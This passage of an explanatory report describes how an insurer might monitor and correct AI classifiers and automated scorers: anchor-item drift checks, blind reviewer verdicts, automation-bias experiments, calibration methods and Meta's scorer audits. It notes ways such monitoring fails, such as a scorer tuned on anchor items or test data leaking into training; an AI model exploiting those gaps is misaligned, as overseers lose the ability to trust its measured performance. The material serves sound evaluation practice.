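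Calibration cut the GPT pair's disagreement over which proposals to accept from 33% to 19%, but it could not change which proposals ranked highest. The ranking would matter to the insurer if it used the scores to decide which claims people should check first.

Keeping the old version of the scorer may sacrifice little accuracy, at least for a while. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of a model from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, on three sets of paired answers. None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable difference in how often the model picked the better answer.

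### Changes that anchor items miss

Li's method tracks the average gap, so it can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the insurer's anchor items are 100 wrong answers and 100 sound ones. Before an update, the scorer flags 80 of the wrong answers and 15 of the sound ones. Afterwards, it flags 70 and 25. It flags 95 items both times, so the average gap stays the same, but the net detection rate falls from 0.65 to 0.45. The insurer could catch this by running separate bets on the wrong and the sound answers. This makes four running totals, so a 5% limit gives a threshold of 80.

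Similarly, the new version of Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so the overall shift looked small. The measured shift therefore depends on how many weak and strong items the anchor set contains. The two GPT versions disagreed on 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions for the anchor items but on 33% for the other proposals, so measuring only the anchor items would underestimate the effect.

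A change confined to one type of case is also hard to see, because a random set of 200 anchor items includes only about ten water-damage claims. The anchor items can also become less representative of current work as new products and new kinds of claim appear.

Anchor items lose their value if someone uses them to improve the scorer. An engineer who rewrites the scorer's prompt until it matches the human labels on those 200 items may correct its scores on them without improving its scores on anything else. The items could also end up in a supplier's training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes the same danger for published tests, where earlier exposure can make a model look more capable than it is. The insurer should keep a separate set for tuning and limit who can see the anchor labels.

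The labels also record a standard that people may later revise. If the insurer decides in March to cover some gradual leaks and updates the scorer's instructions to match, the scorer's output will start to differ from the old labels on those claims. The alarm would correctly signal that the scorer had changed, but the error would be in the labels. Li recommends periodically relabelling anchor items against the current standard, but leaves open how often to do it and how to choose replacements.

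### Replacing anchor items

The insurer can replace the anchor items in stages so that old and new ones overlap. Each quarter, reviewers could label 50 recent answers blind, and the same version of the scorer would mark these answers and the 50 oldest anchor items in the same week. The insurer would remove the 50 oldest items only after this scoring, and would keep the other 150.

The overlap shows how much of a difference comes from the items. Suppose the scorer's marks on the letters, from 0 to 4, average 0.1 below the reviewers' on the outgoing items and 0.3 below on the new ones. The scorer was the same for both, so the difference of 0.2 comes from the items or their labels. The insurer therefore uses 0.3 below as the baseline for the new items. If it had swapped the sets without an overlap, it might have concluded that the scorer had become harsher. A large difference between the sets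 is worth investigating, because it could mean that someone has tuned the scorer on the old set.

The replacement should not coincide with an update to the scorer, or the insurer won't be able to separate the two effects. If an update arrives in the same week, the insurer should first test it on the complete old set. When the written standard changes, reviewers should relabel every anchor item that the change affects, and the insurer should keep the old labels on file so that it can still interpret earlier results. (Blind re-rating of old items can also reveal a change in the reviewers.)

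Each new baseline starts a new round of betting, with its own chance of a false alarm. Four rounds a year at 5% each allow up to a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the limit for the whole year at 5%, the insurer would allow 1.25% per round, which raises the threshold for five criteria from 200 to 800. In the letters example, with every item one mark low, the running total would take only about eight more items to get from 200 to 800.

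## Designing the review screen

Reviewers may judge the same output differently depending on what else the screen shows them, so a layout that helps with one task can interfere with another. The insurer's ratification sample has to record what people would decide without the classifier, whereas daily claim approvals only have to be correct.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Designers have hoped that people would rely less on an AI if they had to commit to their own answer first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people think for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea in 2021, and it reduced overreliance, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). Later results were mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that cognitive forcing worked more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But three versions failed in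 a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants less inclined to think hard.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested it with an AI that got worse during the experiment. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The experimenters told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but made it right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, and finally none.

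Participants' accuracy after seeing the AI's answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering first did not help. In the last block, people who had answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. With only 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the result makes a large benefit from answering first unlikely in that block.

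In the last block, each sound also came with a picture of a different recording. Schlicker and colleagues can't say how much of the overall decline came from this mismatch and how much from the AI's errors. But the mismatch was already present when people gave their first answers, and those showed no significant decline in accuracy. On average, people became less accurate only after they saw the AI's output.

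Changing their answers was reasonable if they believed the instructions. Suppose a physician is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, and

$$\Pr(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + (1-a)h}.$$

For a physician who is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is 96% accurate, this gives 89%. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the true figure is 25%, and the physician should keep the original answer. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. An up-to-date accuracy figure might have helped them more than answering first, although the trial did not test this.

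### Keeping the first verdict for measurement

The same trial shows why ratification still needs blind verdicts. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, yet the group that answered first agreed with it in 48% of their final answers. If a hospital had used those final answers as reference labels, the AI would have scored 48% instead of 0%.

Most participants did not notice the fault, but an analyst could have detected it by comparing participants' first answers with the AI's. If those first answers were right 75% of the time throughout, with errors independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with the AI on 70% of recordings in the first block, 50% in the third and 25% in the last. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect such faults, because they can monitor many cases at once.

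The insurer should therefore save each reviewer's first verdict and lock it before the classifier's answer appears. Meta also has its reviewers judge blind first. For the ratification sample, it's safer to hide all the classifier's answers until the reviewer has finished the batch. In the heart-sound trial, people became less confident in their own first answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were no less accurate. Seeing the classifier's answers to earlier claims could similarly affect later verdicts that are supposed to be blind.

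If the daily approval screen records both verdicts, the insurer can also measure how its staff respond to advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one measure of automation bias, how often a wrong output makes someone abandon a correct first judgement. The insurer should also count how often staff keep a wrong first judgement after seeing correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification and then saw an AI's advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets followed incorrect advice less often than the public did (3.9% against 9.0%), but were not similarly better at accepting correct advice.

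Answering first can't help when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, so a match between their answers doesn't guarantee that either is correct. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes research in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect called false confirmation.

For daily decisions, the case for showing reviewers the AI's answer depends on how accurate the AI is compared with them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who has not responded. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. Reviewers who saw its recommendations accepted some wrong ones but caught most of them, and the correct recommendations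 improved their accuracy more than overreliance reduced it.

The insurer could use blind verdicts in daily work. If a reviewer's first verdict conflicts with the classifier's answer, a second reviewer, instead of the first, could consider both answers without knowing which came from the classifier. This would cost more, so the insurer might reserve it for large claims. None of these studies tested this practice, so the insurer should compare its results with those of ordinary approvals before adopting it.

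### Asking people to review suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether people produce reference labels more quickly by checking suggestions than by choosing labels themselves. The study involved 410 online workers. In the main experiment, they labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people judged each excerpt and could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

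A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a plain list, a list attributed to AI, or highlighted choices in the form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

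Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, when the labels were highlighted. But the plain lists also had a large effect, even though workers had to enter each label themselves. So Project Kaleidoscope's rule that reviewers must pick from the standard's own options may do little to keep their labels independent, at least when the task is this subjective.

Schroeder and colleagues then compared the same GPT-4 labels with both sets of workers' labels, using the majority verdict of the five workers. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. The labels from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, also stayed the same, but its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers reviewed its own suggestions.

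The labels workers chose with GPT-4's suggestions were not necessarily worse. With 20 options, unaided workers may have missed some that applied, and their agreement with each other in an earlier test had been only low to moderate. The experiment had no expert labels to show which set was better. But even if the labels chosen with suggestions were better, a team couldn't use them as an independent check on GPT-4, because GPT-4 influenced them.

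Agreement between workers isn't a safeguard, because everyone sees the same suggestions. The suggestions can also change the conclusions drawn from the labels. In the control group, "Basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts and was the rarest of three motives for getting vaccinated. Among workers who saw the plain list, it applied to 19 and tied for second most common.

Workers also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase may have come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, so asking reviewers whether they feel sure would not have exposed the problem.

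### Saying that the score came from an AI

The source named on the screen may also affect how far reviewers correct a mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and was told at random that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. The screen also showed which of the student's five answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark.

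One version had four right answers and a fair mark of 8, and the other had one right answer and a fair mark of 2. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers left a larger gap if they thought it came from an AI. The paper reports a gap 22% larger after adjusting for differences between teachers and areas, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one for harsh marks.

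Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they thought the AI was competent. This explanation is tentative, since teachers gave their opinions of the grader after choosing a mark. It's also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teachers considered human graders more able than AI ones in both versions.

Teachers made large errors whichever source the screen named. The suggested mark was three points out, and teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points out on average, even though they had the information they needed. The experiment can't show how much the suggested mark contributed to these errors, because every teacher saw one.

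In the conversation study, workers adopted GPT-4's labels at similar rates whether or not the screen mentioned AI, so the insurer shouldn't expect an "AI-generated" notice to make staff more careful. The result for harsh marks suggests that the notice could even make staff less likely to overturn a wrongful refusal. For the ratification sample, the insurer can avoid this problem by showing neither the classifier's answer nor its source.

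### Showing confidence and explanations

Reviewers use confidence figures to decide where to spend their time. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That may be efficient if confident predictions are usually right. At the insurer, though, reviewers would put less effort into checking claims marked "90% sure", where 22% of the answers are wrong.

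Reviewers checking whether those confidences are accurate should not see them, because the figures could affect how many errors they find. Claims staff who approve payments need some guide to the risk, so their screen should show the latest ratified figure, 78%, instead of the old 90%.

Hiding the AI's predictions from everyone would also have a drawback. People in the fact-checking experiment gave the predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overestimated how precise their own information was. Staff who do the same would benefit from seeing accurate confidence levels, even if some then put too little effort into cases where the AI was confident.

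Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. An explanation helps if it lets reviewers find the evidence quickly.

Suppose the insurer's classifier marks a burst-pipe claim as payable. If the screen explains this in a fluent paragraph about sudden damage, the reviewer has to read the whole file to check it. A screen could instead show "sudden leak, clause 4, plumber's report, page 3" and link to both passages, which the reviewer can open in a few seconds to see whether they support the answer. The links could still omit a page with evidence against paying, so they are better for finding false statements than for showing that nothing is missing.

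*AI Watchdog* also describes a design that split data-analysis tasks into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit. Users became better at checking and steering the results. The insurer could similarly show the date of the leak, its cause and the relevant clause as separate findings. A reviewer who knows the date is wrong could then correct that one finding instead of disputing the whole explanation.

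### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Many screens let people approve an output with one click but ask for a correction or a reason when they reject it. Permission prompts in coding tools can have the same imbalance. The insurer's standard has it too, because it requires a written reason for each failure. If each reason takes three minutes to write, a reviewer who fails 22 of 100 claims works 66 minutes longer than one who passes them all.

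Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of such extra work on 2,784 online workers. The workers looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, the screen showed a figure "according to the AI". The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. All the workers had to mark each figure "correct" or "incorrect", and half also had to type the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect".

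The results cover the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Workers who had to type a figure let more errors through but rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. The difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so takes more effort. This is right, but the report omits that overall accuracy did not fall. The extra work made people more inclined to accept correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones, and the benefits roughly cancelled out the harm.

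The balance would probably be different for the insurer. Only 22% of its "90% sure" answers are wrong, compared with four of the seven suggestions in the experiment. If extra work made reviewers accept more answers, both right and wrong, their measured accuracy might rise because most of the answers are right. But they would also miss more errors, and a missed error can cost the company much more than an unnecessary second look.

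Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. The insurer could adapt this and still collect written reasons. Reviewers would first mark every claim in the batch pass or fail, and the software would lock those verdicts. The reviewers would then write their reasons for the failures, in time set aside for it. They would soon learn that failing a claim creates work later, so the insurer might also have them explain a random selection of passes.

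In this experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, though it was small and most people could not expect to win it. Workers who were less favourable towards AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who tend to view the technology more favourably, may miss errors when they evaluate automated systems. The insurer should therefore include reviewers from outside the team that built the classifier.

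### Evidence beyond the AI's account

None of these precautions helps if the screen leaves out the fact that would reveal the error. Suppose the reviewer sees only the insurer's software's summary of each claim. If the summary omits the plumber's note about a rotten floor, even a careful reviewer will pass the claim as a sudden leak. If summaries omit the deciding fact in 30 of the 220 errors, even perfect reviewers can catch at most 190.

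In an earlier experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and background information about the case (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The background information improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so. The insurer's reviewers may also gain more from seeing the policy, photographs and correspondence than from another automated opinion.

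People can still overlook evidence on the screen. In the emissions experiment, workers could see the company's original table beneath the AI's figure. They caught 82% of the figures with garbled digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise, even though a summary of the rules appeared on every screen.

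In one table, by contrast, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of workers accepted it. To see why it was right, they needed to understand two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity. A better layout might help people match a figure to the right row, but cases like this call for training or a specialist. The insurer could give its reviewers the original file and let them send a claim to someone who knows the relevant clause. In the meantime, reviewers could choose the "cannot judge" option in the insurer's standard instead of guessing.

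### Choosing the better of two outputs

Reviewers often find it hard to give a consistent mark for qualities such as clarity. Comparative judgement avoids marks by showing them two pieces of work and asking which is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a statistical basis for the method in 1927. Each reviewer makes many such choices, and software finds the quality scores that fit all the choices best. In one common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a piece with score $a$ beats one with score $b$ is

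$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

Two equally good pieces each win half the time. A piece that is one unit better wins 73% of the time, and one that is two units better wins 88%.

Asking reviewers to choose between two outputs removes much of the effect of severity. A harsh reviewer might score two letters to policyholders at 1 and 2 out of 4, while a lenient one scores them at 3 and 4, yet both prefer the second letter. The comparison does not remove differences in what reviewers value. Zhang and Esposito's two interview reviewers, for instance, differed far more over delays than over the structure of the conversation. They might well disagree if asked to choose between a prompt but muddled interview and a slow but orderly one.

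Reviewers can also use paired choices to check an automated scorer's marks. Suppose a scorer marks the insurer's letters from 0 to 4, and the insurer keeps some older letters whose marks reviewers have already agreed on. Reviewers, without seeing any marks, compare these older letters with new ones that the scorer gave a 3. If the scorer's 3 means the same as the reviewers' 3, the new letters should win about half their comparisons with older letters marked 3.

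Now suppose the new letters win only 27% of those comparisons, and 73% of their comparisons with older letters marked 2. According to the model, the new letters are one unit worse than the 3s and one unit better than the 2s, so they are worth about 2.5 and the scorer is half a mark too generous. Comparing the new letters only with each other would show which were better, but not whether any met the standard, so it would not reveal a decline that affected them all equally.

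None of the experiments on heart sounds, conversations, exam marks or emissions tables used paired comparisons, so they can't show whether the method protects reviewers from an AI's influence. The Chatbot Arena test by Lee and colleagues is independent evidence that a small share of human choices can reduce an automated scorer's bias. But it used general chatbot answers, and the results may differ for essays or letters marked against a written standard.

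The method can take many judgements. If each of 100 letters appears in ten comparisons, reviewers make 500 choices, whereas two reviewers who each mark every letter give 200 marks. A comparison may be quicker than a mark, but it requires reading two letters. Some software saves effort by using earlier results to decide which letters to pair next. This can make the scores look more reliable than they are, because a letter that won its first few comparisons by luck may then be paired mostly with strong letters and never lose to the weak ones that would expose the mistake.

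The screen should also randomise which letter appears on the left, in case reviewers favour one side, and hide which system wrote each letter. This is a convenient way to compare an old and a new version of the same system. If reviewers prefer the new version in 60 of 100 independent pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the result is only just enough to suggest a real improvement.

For the insurer's decisions about whether to pay, reviewers need to judge each claim separately against the policy. Paired comparison doesn't suit these decisions, because a reviewer could correctly say which of two payments was better justified even if the insurer should have paid neither claim.

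## Turning reviewers' verdicts into corrections

When a reviewer's blind verdict conflicts with the classifier's answer, the classifier, the reviewer or the written standard may be at fault. If the insurer assumes the reviewer is always right and refits the classifier to match, it builds the reviewers' mistakes and the gaps in the standard into the correction. So someone has to settle the disputed claims before an analyst changes any numbers.

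### Deciding what to correct

A senior reviewer can usually find the cause of a dispute by checking the evidence, then the standard, then the two verdicts. Here are four disputes over burst pipes.

| What the senior reviewer finds | What to correct |
|---|---|
| The classifier never received the plumber's report | The data supplied to the classifier, which then judges the claim again |
| The standard is clear, and the reviewer misread the date of the leak | The label |
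| The standard doesn't mention pipes that freeze in an empty house | The standard, and every label that depends on the new rule |
| The standard is clear, and the reviewer applied it correctly | The classifier, if the same error recurs |

When it is hard to tell whether a reviewer made a mistake or the standard has a gap, the insurer can give the claim to two more qualified reviewers without telling them that anyone has disputed it. If they both reach the classifier's answer, the first reviewer probably made a mistake. If they agree on the facts but read the rule differently, the standard needs rewriting.

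These rulings can change the measured calibration error. Suppose senior reviewers found that 30 of the 220 apparent errors among the "90% sure" claims were the original reviewers' mistakes, and that another 60 depended on how one ambiguous clause was read. The classifier would then be right on 81% of those claims, or on 87% if the company adopted the classifier's reading of the clause. An analyst who had lowered the 90% to 78% before these rulings would have made the classifier underconfident.

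As with disputes between reviewers, settling only the claims on which the reviewers and the classifier disagree misses the mistakes they share. Suppose the classifier is right on 780 of 1,000 claims and reviewers misjudge 5% of them at random. They fail 39 correct answers and pass 11 wrong ones, so the classifier appears to be right 75.2% of the time. A senior reviewer who settles every dispute correctly restores the 39 correct answers but never sees the 11 wrong ones. The figure rises to 79.1%, about a point too high. The error would be larger if the reviewers and the classifier tended to make the same mistakes, so senior reviewers should also check a random sample of the claims on which reviewers and the classifier agreed.

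### Refitting with one number

Once the labels are settled, an analyst can correct the classifier's confidences without retraining it. The simplest method works on log-odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.20. For any confidence $p$, the corrected confidence $p'$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the insurer, dividing by $T = 1.74$ turns 90% into 78%.

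| Stated confidence | Log-odds | Divided by 1.74 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.26 | 78% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.64 | 93% |

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence using a single number, $T$. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, software chooses $T$ by minimising the log loss on a separate set of labelled cases. The log loss penalises giving a low probability to the right answer. The correction doesn't change the classifier's preferred answer on each claim or the ranking of claims by confidence.

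Estimating $T$ doesn't take much data because it is a single number. With 100 labelled claims from the 90% row alone, $T$ could be anywhere between about 1.2 and 2.6, while 1,000 would narrow the range to about 1.5 to 2.0. In a test on an image classifier, *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.011 when temperature scaling used 5,000 labelled images and 0.024 when it used 250.

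The greater risk is that the correction suits some confidence levels but not others. The table predicts that answers marked "70% sure" are right 62% of the time. If reviewers find that they are right 70% of the time, the correction has made that row less accurate while improving another.

Temperature scaling adjusts all confidence levels with one number, so it also can't fix an error that affects one answer more than the other. Suppose half of the "90% sure" answers are "payable" and are right 70% of the time, and half are "not payable" and are right 86% of the time. Overall, 78% are right, so temperature scaling gives both groups 78%. This leaves the insurer eight points too confident in the "payable" answers and eight points underconfident in the "not payable" ones.

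### More flexible corrections

Platt scaling uses two numbers. Yanran Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, writes it as

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's probability that the claim is payable. Setting $a$ to 0.61 and $b$ to −0.48 corrects both groups exactly. A 90% chance that a claim is payable becomes 70%, and a 10% chance becomes 14%, which means 86% confidence that the claim is not payable.

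The only assumption isotonic regression makes about the shape of the error is that a higher stated confidence should never lead to a lower corrected one. Suppose the 70% and 80% rows contain 100 claims each, and reviewers find 66% correct in the first and 62% in the second. The corrected figure can't fall from the first row to the second, so the method gives both rows 64%. The insurer can't then use the corrected figures to decide which of those claims to check first, and should keep the original confidences for that purpose.

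This freedom makes isotonic regression prone to overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the sample. If the classifier's five most confident answers all happen to be right, the method assigns them a confidence of 100%. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) tested both methods on one type of classifier with between 32 and 8,192 labelled cases, and Platt scaling did better when there were fewer than about 2,000 cases. The scikit-learn documentation suggests isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 cases.

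Those thresholds are rough, and in some settings the choice of method barely matters. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) fitted automated marks to human ones using 50 to 295 labels. The average error was about 0.45 points with either isotonic regression or a two-parameter curve, and the methods never differed by more than 0.005 points, though the two-parameter curve varied less between random samples.

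Researchers have also reached opposite conclusions about isotonic regression. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared corrections for five models that predict which telephone customers will leave. Isotonic regression was best on four, while temperature scaling failed on models whose probabilities formed two clusters. But *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compared methods on many datasets with more than two possible answers, and isotonic regression had the worst log loss.

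The difference in measures probably explains part of the conflict. Log loss penalizes a confident mistake very heavily, and isotonic regression can produce confidences of 0% and 100%. The customer study used calibration error and the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities), which penalize such mistakes less.

A correction can also harm a classifier that didn't need one. In the customer study, Platt scaling made already well-calibrated models slightly worse. One protection is to penalise corrections that move far from the original confidences, so that a small sample can justify only a small change. Yanran Li uses such a penalty for a correction with three parameters. *Structured Matrix Scaling* found that corrections with more parameters did harm on more datasets, but that a well-designed penalty prevented this.

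### Fitting the figure that people will use

Analysts can refit an automated scorer's marks in much the same way. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 methods at Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. They used five datasets in which people and models had marked the same texts from 1 to 5, and kept 30% of the items for testing. Their proposed method matches percentiles, so if people give a 5 to a fifth of the texts, the scorer's top fifth also get a 5. It reduced the median error by 31%.

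Extra labels soon made little difference. Using the whole labelled pool instead of a tenth of it reduced the error of methods fitted in a single pass by only 4.3%. For methods that learn from one item or small batch at a time, stopping after 200 labels worked better than five rules for detecting when to stop.

No method worked well on the dataset where each item had its own marking criteria. Subasic and colleagues therefore recommend a separate correction for each criterion. The insurer would correct its scorer's marks for clarity separately from its marks for accuracy.

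Refitting barely changed how well the scorers ranked the texts. If a scorer gives a muddled letter a higher mark than a clear one, moving the whole scale up or down leaves the two letters in the wrong order. Refitting can also compress the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a panel of models that marked more harshly than medical experts. Isotonic regression on 300 expert scores raised the models' marks, but the highest possible mark was still 5, so good and excellent diagnoses ended up closer together.

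An analyst also has to fit the right quantity. Suppose each of 100 letters has a 60% chance of getting an 8 out of 9 from reviewers and a 40% chance of getting a 5, and the pass mark is 7. A correction fitted to the average gives every letter 6.8. That matches the expected average but puts every letter below the pass mark, when reviewers would pass about 60.

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found this problem in an audit of 33 automated scorers and scoring set-ups. Workers with experience of the relevant job had rated AI responses on a nine-point scale and found 61.1% acceptable. The scorers' estimates of that share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Isotonic regression removed almost all the bias in the average mark, but estimating the share of acceptable responses by counting corrected marks of at least 7 still typically produced an error of 10.7 percentage points. Directly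 fitting the probability of acceptance reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because assigning every response the same probability, taken from the labelled data, did about as well. Even after correction, the best scorer explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, though each response had a single rating, so some of the remaining variation was disagreement among workers. Before the insurer pays for a complicated correction, it should check whether giving every claim 78% works as well, because if it does, the classifier's confidences add nothing.

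### Moving a threshold

The insurer can also leave the confidences uncorrected and change the level at which staff act on them. Suppose staff pay a claim without further enquiries when the classifier's stated confidence that it is payable is at least 90%, and managers want answers at this cut-off to be right 90% of the time. Under the one-number correction, answers with a stated confidence of about 98% are right 90% of the time, so managers could raise the cut-off to 98%. This would select the same claims as correcting the confidences and keeping the cut-off at 90%.

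Moving the cut-off is simpler if staff use the confidences only for this decision. Correcting the confidences is better if staff also read them on screen or use them to predict the number of errors.

An analyst can tell whether a proposed cut-off is safe only from labels on claims above it. To confirm an accuracy of about 90% to within three points, reviewers have to judge roughly 385 of those claims. Cut-offs can also overfit. If an analyst tries 20 and keeps the one with the fewest errors, some of its apparent advantage will be luck, and it will produce more errors on new claims.

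### Rewriting the scorer's instructions

If the senior reviewer finds that an automated scorer misunderstands a rule, refitting its marks won't help much, and its instructions need rewriting. In the rubric method tested by Kleinkop and colleagues, a stronger model writes six new rubrics from scratch and six revisions of the current one. The system tests these 12 and the current rubric on the same human-marked items and keeps the best, which may be the current one.

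Each revision used a batch of 20 to 152 newly marked items, few enough that a rubric can become too specialised in recent cases. In one set of tests, after the mix of conversations changed abruptly, two versions of the method made errors 8% and 12% larger than the original instructions did. By the end of the stream, after further revisions, their errors were 32% and 25% smaller. Across all the tests, every rewriting method eventually beat the original instructions, although most did not regain their earlier advantage.

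The insurer should test a rewritten rubric on older types of claim as well as the ones that prompted the change. It also has to measure the true- and false-positive rates again, as it does after any change to the scorer.

### How Meta corrects people, guidelines and scorers

Meta runs chatbots that answer businesses' customers using each firm's catalogue, prices and procedures. A conversation can fail because the model made a mistake or because the business never supplied the necessary fact. Meta can fix the model but has to ask the business for missing facts, so its scorers report the two kinds of failure separately. Luo and Gao describe how people check and correct these scorers.

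1. For each sampled conversation, the scorer and a reviewer choose labels independently, and the reviewer doesn't see the scorer's.
2. If the labels match, the label stands.
3. If they differ, a second reviewer, chosen for quality, sees both labels and the scorer's reasoning and makes the final decision.
4. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.
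5. Depending on the cause of the dispute, staff correct the reviewer, revise the guideline or improve the scorer.

The second reviewer sees the scorer's reasoning, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could influence the final label. The audits are meant to catch such mistakes.

Meta also keeps the facts about each business in one store and records every version. This prevents disputes caused only by two scorers using different versions of a price list. Meta adds settled cases to test sets for reviewers, and it tests new versions of the scorers on a separate, fixed set of expert-approved cases before release.

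The table shows the scorers' net detection rates at four successive audits. The last column gives the rates for people working with AI assistance at the final audit.

| What the scorers had to detect | Initial audit | Second | Third | Final audit | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model failures | −0.022 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
| Missing knowledge | 0.299 | 0.45 | 0.518 | 0.686 | 0.553 |

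The scorers had been in use for more than a year before the first audit, and the usual measures for each part of the system had looked acceptable. But together the scorers detected model failures no better than chance. Small errors can add up this way when a system combines many scorers. If ten scorers each wrongly flag 5% of sound conversations, their mistakes are independent, and one flag is enough to report a failure, the system wrongly flags about 40% of sound conversations.

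Refitting could not have repaired the initial scorer, since its flags carried almost no information about model failures. (A scorer that is reliably wrong is easier to repair. As Yanran Li points out, one that is right 30% of the time on yes/no questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because an analyst can reverse its answers.)

At the final audit, the scorers alone did better than people with AI on missing knowledge and worse on model failures. Luo and Gao give no margins of error, so either difference could be due to chance. They suggest that automation may suit missing knowledge because that work involves systematically checking a firm's records.

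In another comparison, people and scorers together correctly judged whether a chatbot had completed the customer's task in 82% of conversations for each of two chatbots. Scorers alone were right on 75% to 76%, and people alone on 68% to 75%. The paper doesn't state the sample sizes, but all the percentages for the first chatbot fit a sample of 78 conversations. If the sample was that small, the combined approach was right on only five more conversations than the scorers alone.

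### Correcting the reviewers

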